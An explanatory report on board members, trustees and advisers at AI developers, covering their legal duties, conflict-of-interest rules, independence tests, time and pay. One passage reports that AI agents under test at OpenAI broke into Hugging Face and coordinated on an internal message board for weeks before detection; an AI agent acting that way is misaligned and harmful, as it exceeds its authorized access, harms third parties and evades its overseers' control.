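# Part-time and non-executive roles at AI developers: duties, conflicts of interest and oversight

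## What part-time and non-executive roles exist at AI developers?

AI developers are companies that build AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, which has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, makes Grok. People who do not work full-time at these companies carry out much of the formal oversight of them. Some sit on the board of directors, while others elect directors, attend board meetings without a vote, or give advice under a contract. Many have a main job elsewhere, such as running a bank or teaching at a university. A few founders also count as part-time or non-executive, because they divide their time between several companies or have stopped running the one they started.

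### What a board does

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a first sale of shares to the public. Management (the chief executive and other executives) runs the business day to day, including hiring engineers, training models and setting prices. Boards meet only occasionally and work largely from papers that management prepares. Some directors are also managers, such as the chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). A director with no management job is called a non-executive director or, in American usage, an outside director.

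Every director, executive or not, owes the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and to put the company's interests before their own. For example, if a developer's board has to choose between two chip suppliers, each director must study the offers properly and vote for the one that is better for the developer.

Suppose one director owns shares in one of the suppliers. That director has a conflict of interest, which is a financial interest, second position or relationship that could sway a decision made for the company. Having a conflict is not misconduct, and people with long careers in business can hardly avoid them. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the director does not vote and ideally does not join the discussion or see the papers. A director who reads both bids and then abstains still knows the rival supplier's price.

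An organization's legal form determines what counts as its interest. Directors of a charity serve its charitable mission. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, its directors must balance those returns against the interests of people the company materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

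### The roles compared

These roles differ a good deal in their rights and duties, even when their titles sound alike. The entries for pay and papers describe usual practice, but individual contracts vary.

| Role | Vote on the board? | Board papers? | Legal duties | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-executive director:** board member with no management job | Yes | Yes | Full fiduciary duty | Usually a fee, often partly in shares; an investor's representative may take nothing |
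| **Independent director:** non-executive director who also passes a stated test of having no ties that could sway judgment | Yes | Yes | Full fiduciary duty | Usually a fee, often partly in shares |
| **Non-executive chair:** leads the board but not the company | Yes | Yes, and helps to set the agenda | Full fiduciary duty | Usually more than other directors |
| **Board observer:** attends meetings | No | Usually, though the company may hold some back | Normally no director's duties; often a contract to keep secrets | Usually nothing from the company |
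| **Trustee:** member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, but votes with the other trustees on who fills certain board seats | No automatic right as a director would have; depends on the trust's arrangements | Duties under the terms of the trust | Paid for time and service, with no shares |
| **Part-time adviser** | No | Only what the company chooses to share | Whatever the contract contains, typically confidentiality | Anything from nothing to fees or shares |
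| **Founder who has stepped back** | Only with a board seat | Only with a board seat, as a rule | Full fiduciary duty with a board seat | Varies; often the main reward is the value of shares already owned |

"Independent" is the label most likely to mislead. It means that a director passed a particular test, and the tests vary by stock exchange and company. SpaceX counts Donald Harrison as an independent director although he is a senior executive at Google, which does business with SpaceX and has invested in it. The board reviewed those ties before deciding that he was independent, according to a summary of the company's filing in Stockopedia's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*.

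Advisers have much less power than directors, since a company can reject their advice. In April 2025 OpenAI convened an outside Nonprofit Commission to gather views on how its philanthropy should work. The commission wrote a report with recommendations. OpenAI's board published it with a statement of thanks but kept the power to decide what to do.

### Who holds the roles in December 2026

**OpenAI** has two boards because a charity controls the business. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the charity has been the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every Group director and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, even though it held only 26% of the Group's shares when the restructuring closed. All the directors sit on both boards except Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano,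 an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. Both are directors of the Foundation but only non-voting observers at the Group. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole organization, and Christiano is a member.

Bret Taylor, a co-founder of the AI company Sierra, is the non-executive chair of both boards. Altman is the only OpenAI executive among the eleven Foundation directors named in OpenAI's list and later announcements. Two others run large banks. David Vélez founded and leads Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Robin Vince heads BNY in New York. The OpenAI Foundation announced their appointment to both boards in July 2026. A list from The Information, last updated in November 2025, gives the backgrounds of the longer-serving members. Adam D'Angelo is chief executive of the question-and-answer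 site Quora, and Adebayo Ogunlesi runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at BlackRock. Sue Desmond-Hellmann used to lead the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman was Sony's general counsel, and Paul Nakasone directed the National Security Agency.

A role at a developer can also create a conflict of interest in a person's main job, as Christiano's position shows. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano's recusal in the government post covers all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations.

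**Anthropic** became a listed company on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove four of its seven directors. Ordinary shareholder votes decide the other three seats, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, whereas OpenAI's chair is not an executive.

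*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, sets out who held each board seat on October 7, shortly before the listing. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Yasmin Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, represented investors, and Dario and Daniela Amodei held the other two filled seats. The trust's fourth seat was empty. Anthropic had said when announcing Narasimhan's appointment that it gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time, but another trust-chosen director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, leaving three directors on each side. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could normally break a tie, so one unfilled part-time seat significantly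 affected the balance of power between the two sides.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, lets directors consider the public interest but makes them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created the trust and gave it a special class of shares with no economic value. The shares carried the right to elect a growing number of directors over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees also advise the board and management, and they choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

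Four of the five trustee positions had holders in late October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, who is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, now at the Brookings Institution;
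- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard University.

In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left the fifth seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Stubbs has kept a main job on the Harvard faculty and still sits on a faculty committee on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* (2026). Until shortly before joining the trust, Stubbs was also the faculty's senior adviser on generative AI, and in that role helped secure access to Claude and other models.

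SpaceX became an AI developer by buying xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). SpaceX listed its shares that June. A draft filing, SpaceX's *DRS/A*, names Elon Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk also has enough votes to elect the entire board. This makes SpaceX a "controlled company", meaning that one holder or group has over half the voting power. Stock exchange rules excuse controlled companies from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic is also a controlled company, through its founders' votes, but its founders do not elect the trust's four directors.

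The outside members of SpaceX's board are mostly investors. Antonio Gracias, founder of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, has served since 2010. A summary of the board republished by the radio station KFGO lists the venture investor Steve Jurvetson as an independent director and notes his long-standing ties to Musk. Roelof Botha of the venture firm Sequoia Capital joined days after the listing as an independent director and member of the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. Botha was finance chief at PayPal when Musk ran it, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Harrison, the Google executive, has been a director since 2015.

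**Google DeepMind** is wholly owned by Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, so Alphabet's directors have final authority over it. Because they are also responsible for Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses, an outside director of Alphabet has a much wider job than one at Anthropic.

### Why companies use part-timers

The basic argument for outside directors is that executives are badly placed to judge their own chief executive, because they work for that person. Outside directors have another income and a separate reputation, so they can disagree more easily. The OpenAI Foundation gave a similar reason for appointing Christiano, saying that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". An appointment announcement is not evidence that a particular director will do so.

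Companies also use these seats to get knowledge that their own staff lack. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it cited his experience of bringing more than 35 new medicines through development and approval in a heavily regulated industry. It presented Fontaine as an expert on national security. Anthropic said Bernanke will serve as a trustee and contribute to its research on how AI affects the economy. Some people of that standing will accept a part-time job at a developer, though few would take a full-time one.

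Contacts and credibility also matter, particularly for a company that wants to sell shares. OpenAI chose its two bank chiefs while it was considering a listing as early as 2027, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the choice as preparation for public investors. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but in its announcement OpenAI cited the pair's experience with technology and large institutions and did not mention a listing. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs and belongs to several business associations, so would bring useful introductions in any case.

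Such people are busy for the same reasons that developers want them as directors. Vince runs a bank and sits on the boards of a hospital and an arts center as well as OpenAI's two boards. Narasimhan runs Novartis, is a trustee of the University of Chicago, and is a director of the American drug industry's trade association. With these commitments, neither can follow a developer's work as closely as its executives do.

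Outside directors spend less time at the company, so they also know less about it, and much of what they do know comes from the managers they are supposed to check. A director who visits a few times a year has limited means of finding out what the chief executive has left out. OpenAI's board complained of this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left. People still dispute what happened, and a later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety.

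## Which laws and codes govern these roles?

A company's place of incorporation determines its directors' basic duties. Anthropic and both OpenAI organizations are Delaware corporations, although they work mainly from San Francisco, and SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Listed companies must also follow their stock exchange's rules and federal disclosure rules. These now apply to Anthropic, which closed its public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), as well as to SpaceX and Alphabet. AI-specific laws also apply, depending on where a developer does business and how large it is.

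Nearly all of these rules concern directors, though general laws such as the ban on insider trading also cover observers and advisers.

### Delaware: care, loyalty and oversight

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves of the important facts before they vote, but a Delaware court finds a breach only if they were grossly negligent, which is much worse than careless. They may rely in good faith on reports from officers and qualified experts. That helps part-timers, because a banker on a developer's board cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Delaware also lets a company's charter remove directors' liability for damages for breaching this duty. Most large companies' charters do this, so inattentive outside directors seldom pay anything personally.

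The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and a charter cannot remove liability for breaching it. A director can breach it by steering a contract to their own firm or by knowingly neglecting the job. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings compliance problems to their attention. They must also respond to its warnings.

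The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to a central safety risk in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream. According to the complaint, the company's board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no procedure for managers to report problems. The court let the case proceed. By analogy, an AI developer's board could face a similar claim if it had no regular way of hearing about dangerous behavior by the company's models. This gives the public only limited protection, because such claims usually depend on a violation of law, and directors who set up a reasonable system and read its reports are not liable merely for misjudging a risk.

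### Delaware's safe harbors for conflicted deals

Delaware courts used to review many deals involving a conflict of interest for "entire fairness", which meant the defendants had to prove that both the price and the process were fair. In March 2025 the state rewrote section 144 of its corporation law to give companies more certainty. The new section contains safe harbors. If a deal meets the conditions of one, courts cannot undo it or order directors and officers to pay damages because of the conflict.

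The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) allows three ways to protect a deal between a company and one of its directors, or between the company and another organization in which the director has a position or a financial interest:

- **Approval by directors.** The board or a committee knows the important facts about the deal and the conflict, and a majority of its disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.
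- **Approval by shareholders.** A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders, who are properly informed and under no coercion, are in favor.
- **Fairness.** The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Section 144 does not require a director with a conflict to recuse themselves. The director may count towards the quorum, help to negotiate the deal and vote on it, provided that the other directors know about this involvement and enough disinterested directors approve. Many boards will still ask the director to leave the room.

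Under the act, a director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it and have no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. An interest or relationship is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. The relationship can be a family, financial, professional or employment tie, and the act sets no dollar threshold for materiality.

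The act also makes it easier for companies to show that a director is disinterested. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, a court must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A challenger can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Anthropic's directors can benefit from it now that the company's shares trade on Nasdaq, but OpenAI's cannot because OpenAI is not listed. The law firm Skadden (2025) also explains that being nominated or elected by someone with an interest in a deal does not by itself make a director dependent on that person. Some of Anthropic's directors were elected by its founders' votes, and they could still qualify to judge a deal with the founders.

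Deals with a controlling shareholder must meet stricter conditions. A committee of disinterested directors must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, or the deal must depend from the outset on approval by disinterested shareholders, or the deal must be fair. A controlling shareholder taking the company private by buying out the others needs approval from both the committee and the disinterested shareholders, unless the deal is fair.

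Anthropic may have two controlling shareholders under the act. The term covers a holder with most of the votes in general elections of directors, and also a holder that can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders fit the first description because a company they own holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust fits the second because it elects most of the board. This classification matters more for the founders, because the trust has no financial stake. If Anthropic wanted to buy a startup that the founders' company owned, for example, an ordinary board vote would not be enough for the safe harbor. For the trust, the classification would mainly offer protection. The act frees controlling shareholders from damages for mere carelessness, so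 a poor choice of director would not by itself make the trust liable.

Shareholders challenged the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld them on February 27, 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), the ruling made planning conflicted deals more predictable after several years of upheaval. The law firm Reed Smith writes that the court had to decide whether the safe harbors unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies, and whether the legislature could extinguish claims that had already arisen. The second question mattered because the amendments also cover old transactions, except in cases pending on or before February 17, 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under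 the Amended Delaware Law*, 2025).

According to the official synopsis of the amendments, cited by Skadden, the safe harbors leave directors' core duties in place, and shareholders can still sue outsiders who knowingly help a director breach a duty. The same act limited the records that shareholders can inspect before they sue. With some exceptions, they can now see only a listed set, including board minutes, papers that went to the board and the questionnaires that directors complete about their independence. A shareholder who doubts that an outside director is independent can therefore ask for that person's answers, but must first show a proper purpose and describe the records with reasonable precision.

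### The balancing duty at Anthropic and OpenAI Group

Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and its stated public purpose, but does not rank or weight them. A board could therefore defend either delaying a profitable model because of safety concerns or releasing it because the revenue would pay for safety research.

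Courts give directors wide discretion in balancing profit against the public interest. A decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, so a board can pay its outside directors partly in stock and still ask them to make them.

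Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue the directors under this duty, though other laws might provide a claim. The duty therefore protects directors who want to put safety first more than it compels reluctant ones to do so. At OpenAI Group, conditions agreed with state attorneys general go further and require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

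### Charity directors at the OpenAI Foundation

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets for the public. The foundation has no shareholders to enforce its directors' duties. Federal tax law also forbids a charity from letting insiders take its income for private benefit. If a public charity overpays an insider, the insider owes a 25% tax on the excess, and a manager who knowingly approved the payment can also owe tax.

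The directors who sit on both OpenAI boards owe full duties to both organizations. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court said that holding two directorships does not dilute the duty owed to either company. If the Group planned to sell new shares to investors, for example, these directors might welcome the money for the Group, but they would also have to consider whether the Foundation, as a charity, would receive enough in return for a smaller percentage stake.

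Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The only directors who do not serve on both are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are not on the Group's board.

### Texas law at SpaceX

Shareholders have a harder time suing SpaceX's directors under Texas law than they would under Delaware law. Citing the law professor Ann Lipton, Ervine (2026) explains in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that Texas law shields directors and officers from liability unless a claimant shows fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. In Delaware, a director who profits from an unfair deal can be liable even without intending fraud, unless a safe harbor protects the deal.

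SpaceX has also used an option in Texas law to require a shareholder to hold 3% of the company before bringing a derivative claim, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. The merger valued xAI alone at $250 billion, and 3% of that is $7.5 billion. SpaceX as a whole is worth far more, so very few outside investors can meet the requirement. Delaware law has no minimum holding for ordinary derivative claims.

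SpaceX's outside directors have legal duties, but ordinary shareholders have few ways to enforce them. The company's bylaws send many disputes to the Texas Business Court, require arbitration for others and bar class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. Its charter waives the company's claim to some business opportunities that come to Musk and certain other directors. Musk held about 85% of the votes before the listing, and only holders of Class B shares, which he controls, can remove him as chief executive or chairman.

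### Nasdaq's rules and federal disclosure

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent. Under its Rule 5605, a director counts as independent only if the board decides that he or she has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The rule also excludes some people regardless of the board's opinion, such as anyone the company has employed in the past three years or paid over $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees.

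The rule also bars a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organization from counting as independent if that organization's business with the company exceeds a set limit. Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* gives the limit as $200,000 or 5% of the gross revenue for the year of whichever side receives the money, whichever is more. A director who meets all of the specific criteria can still fail the general test. Under Nasdaq's guidance, owning shares, even many of them, does not by itself rule out independence, so a venture capitalist on the board can qualify.

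Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it does not have to leave executives' pay and the choice of board candidates to independent directors. It must still have an audit committee of at least three members, all independent, and its independent directors must meet regularly without management. A newly listed company needs at least one independent member on the audit committee when it lists and has up to a year to make the whole committee independent.

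Anthropic's exemption depends on a very small margin and on the founders staying involved. According to Lichtenberg, their Class F share disappears if the number of co-founders in the holding company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days. Anthropic would then probably cease to be a controlled company and have to phase in the normal rules. The exemption does not affect the trust's right to fill its four board seats.

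Under federal securities law, a listed company must disclose any of its transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a holder of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, or a close relative of one of these people has a material interest. Item 404 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires the company to name the person, describe the interest, state the sums involved and explain its policy for approving such transactions. The rule does not forbid these transactions, so a listed developer can buy computing power from a director's company if it discloses the purchase.

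These reports are sometimes of limited use. Ervine found that SpaceX's first such disclosures mostly repeated what the press had reported. OpenAI, which has no listed shares, does not yet have to publish such reports. Federal rules also limit who can serve. Antitrust law restricts competitors from sharing directors, and ethics rules restrict what public officials may do outside their posts.

### The UK's duties and governance code

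The UK's Companies Act 2006 covers directors of companies registered in the UK. Those companies include DeepMind Technologies (the London company within Google DeepMind), the UK subsidiaries of American developers, and UK developers such as the image-generation firm Stability AI. The Act does not govern the parent boards of Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, which make the important decisions about these groups.

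Section 175 of the act requires directors to avoid situations, such as a second job at a rival developer, in which their interests conflict or could conflict with the company's. The company's other directors can authorize such a situation in advance, though in a public company only if its constitution allows it. The conflicted director's vote does not count. Section 177 requires directors to declare the nature and extent of any interest in a deal with the company before the company enters into it, unless the interest could not reasonably be regarded as likely to create a conflict or the other directors already know of it. UK law thus has a separate procedure for continuing conflicts, whereas Delaware's section 144 deals with one act or transaction at a time.

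The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to companies in the main category for commercial companies on the London market, wherever they are incorporated. Companies must explain any departure from its detailed provisions, but they may depart from them. The code says that at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executive directors. Its list of circumstances that may impair independence includes:

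- employment by the company or its group within the past five years;
- a material business relationship with the company within the past three years, including as a director or senior employee of another organization that has one;
- representing a significant shareholder;
- serving on the board for more than nine years.

The code is stricter than Nasdaq's rules about whether investors and long-serving directors count as independent. Under the code, Antonio Gracias's length of service alone would cast doubt on his independence, as he has been a SpaceX director since 2010.

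Under the code, candidates should also disclose their other significant commitments and roughly how long these take, and directors need the board's approval before they accept another outside appointment. A full-time executive director should not take on more than one non-executive post at a company in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies, or another significant appointment. Neither Delaware law nor Nasdaq sets a comparable limit. The code does not bind OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX or Alphabet, because none of them has a listing in the relevant London category, but it is a useful comparison.

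### What AI-specific rules require of boards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to prescribing a role for the board. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, and Meta declined to sign.

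Signatories to that chapter agree to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organization, including the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body. They can do this by having a specific board committee or an independent body oversee these risks, and by meeting related conditions for executives and internal checks. For example, the executive who supports and monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to be the kind of oversight body the chapter describes. The chapter does not set a test of independence or working hours for individual members.

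The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it is carried out. The law does not require directors to approve the framework or the release of a model.

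SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel through which employees who work on serious safety risks can report dangers or violations. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. Outside directors therefore receive some safety warnings that managers have not selected for them. A director who reads such a report and ignores it would have a weaker defense if shareholders later brought a *Caremark* claim.

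New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments passed in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It too requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The act lacks California's whistleblower channel and quarterly reports to directors.

None of these laws requires a developer to appoint independent directors with expertise in AI safety. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, compared governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. They propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Companies now set up such committees by choice or by agreement with regulators, and the amendment would make them a permanent legal requirement. It would not by itself make the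 committee's members independent or well informed.

### One director under several tests

Suppose an outside director of a listed AI developer is also the chief executive of one of its customers. The developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, of which $300 million, or 3%, comes from the customer. The customer's own revenue is $12 billion. The New York Stock Exchange's test uses a different base from Nasdaq's. Its limit is 2% of the other company's revenue or $1 million, whichever is greater, according to Securities Lawyer 101. Here the limit is $240 million, so the customer's payments exceed it.

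| Rule | How it applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **Nasdaq** | $300 million is below 5% of the developer's revenue ($500 million) | No automatic bar; the board may find the director independent |
| **New York Stock Exchange** | $300 million is above 2% of the customer's revenue ($240 million) | Not independent |
| **Delaware, section 144** | Depends on the particular decision | Probably not disinterested in the customer's contract, but disinterested in unrelated matters |
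| **UK Companies Act** | The director has an interest in the contract, whatever its size relative to revenue | Must declare it |
| **UK Corporate Governance Code** | The director is a senior employee of an organization with a business relationship that is probably material | Independence in doubt; the board must explain if it decides otherwise |

Whether the director counts as independent under the exchanges' rules can change even if the director does nothing differently. If the customer doubled its spending to $600 million while the developer's revenue stayed the same, the payments would be 6% of that revenue, and Nasdaq's rule would bar the director from counting as independent for that year and the next three. If instead the customer's revenue grew to $20 billion, the original $300 million would be 1.5% of it and would no longer exceed the New York limit.

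Delaware's presumption could help this director when the contract comes up for renewal, because the board has found the director independent under Nasdaq's rules and the customer, not the director, is the party to the contract. But the director runs the customer, which is a strong and specific reason to expect divided loyalty, and a bonus tied to the customer's costs would be another. The developer's safest course is to tell the board about the relationship and have a majority of the disinterested directors approve the renewal. In the UK, the company's articles would determine whether the director could vote, and the standard articles for private companies generally don't allow it.

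A vote on the developer's general price list is a harder case. The customer would gain from lower prices, but so would thousands of others, and the director is not negotiating a deal for anyone. Nasdaq's rule does not address individual votes. In Delaware, the answer would depend on whether the saving was large enough to impair the director's judgment. In the UK, the other directors could authorize the conflict in advance, on condition that the director stays out of pricing discussions.

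## How much time do the roles take, and what do they pay?

An outside director of a large American company typically spends about 250 hours a year on the job, or roughly five a week. OpenAI reported that each of its outside directors worked five hours a week in 2024. The highest-paid of them received about $144,000 that year. Members of Anthropic's trust receive a fee but no shares.

### A director's year

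A listed company's board plans its meetings around the quarterly results. Management sends directors papers, often hundreds of pages, about a week before each main meeting. Committees usually meet first and report to the full board, which normally spends part of its time without managers in the room. The audit committee also meets before the company publishes each set of results. Once a year the board approves a budget, sets the chief executive's pay and prepares for the shareholders' annual meeting. Boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, typically hold seven or eight meetings a year, including some at short notice.

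Between meetings, directors take calls from the chief executive, interview candidates for senior jobs and approve urgent decisions in writing. The chair and committee heads do more of this work than other directors.

In a 2016–17 governance survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, public company directors said they spent an average of about 245 hours a year on the role. That figure is a decade old and relies on directors' own estimates, and those who responded may be more diligent than those who didn't.

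The best public figure for an AI developer is close to this average. American charities must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists their directors' hours and pay. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives an average of five hours a week for each of its eight outside directors, or 260 hours over a full year. The figure is probably a round estimate rather than a record of time worked, because it is the same for Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, and Zico Kolter, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee, as for the other outside directors. For Sam Altman, the chief executive, the return lists five hours a week at the charity and 35 at its related companies.

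The work is also uneven, which an average doesn't show. Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 took five days, during which the directors had little time for anything else. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and only did so after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The agents had been communicating on an internal message board since May 12. Such events can start and finish between two quarterly meetings, so a director has to be free at short notice. That is hard for someone who runs another large organization, particularly if it has a crisis in the same week.

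### How many hours does each new model get?

The table gives a rough estimate of how much time a safety committee member could spend on each major model, after subtracting routine work from the surveyed average of 245 hours. All the other figures in the table are assumptions.

| Use of time | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 8 meetings, at 10 hours each with reading and travel | 80 |
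| One other committee, such as audit | 8 meetings, at 5 hours each with reading | 40 |
| Calls, training and the annual meeting | Spread over the year | 25 |
| **Left for safety work** | 245 minus the above | **100** |

The number of releases is also uncertain, partly because companies differ in what they call a new model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, mentions four recent Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable). Four is a minimum for the year, since the commentary is not meant as a full list. The committee member would have 25 hours per release with four releases, and 12.5 hours with eight.

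Those hours have to cover the safety committee's meetings as well as the reading. At three minutes a page, a 200-page report on a model's safety tests takes ten hours to read. With eight releases a year, the member has 12.5 hours for each, which leaves 2.5 hours to question the people who ran the tests, discuss the results and reach a decision. If a security incident took another 40 hours during the year, the member would have only 7.5 hours per release and could not finish the report.

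The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. A director who sits on no other committee has 40 more hours, and a minor update needs less study than a model with new abilities. Members can also divide the reading, but this helps less on a small committee. In late October 2026, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If each had 100 hours a year for safety work, together they would spend as many hours on it as one full-time employee works in five weeks.

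A committee can't repeat a developer's tests in that time, but it can ask which tests the staff skipped, whether anyone objected to the release, and what result would have stopped it. Having staff who report directly to the committee would probably help more than a few extra hours from each member.

### From unpaid to paid directors at OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's outside directors used to be unpaid. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* cover 2016 to 2024 and show no pay in any year for Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley or Helen Toner. Shivon Zilis received $200,000 in 2020, $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. Will Hurd, a former congressman, received about $67,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. No outside director was paid in 2023.

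The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman that November were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. None of them had ever been on the payroll, so they had no fee to lose. The fourth vote came from Ilya Sutskever, an employee whose pay from OpenAI's related organizations was $300,000 that year. One case shows little about whether being unpaid affected the outside directors' votes, since they may have voted the same way with a fee.

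Most of the board changed after the crisis, and in 2024 OpenAI paid all of its outside directors:

| Outside director | Time on the board in 2024 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Summers | Full year | $143,702 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Full year | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Full year | $140,000 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | From March | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | From March | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | From March | $127,500 |
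| Paul Nakasone | From June | $99,030 |
| Zico Kolter | From August | $53,494 |

Length of service explains only some of these differences. Desmond-Hellmann joined in the same month as Seligman and Simo but earned more than they did, perhaps because of committee work. Taylor received no more than D'Angelo, although companies usually pay a chair extra.

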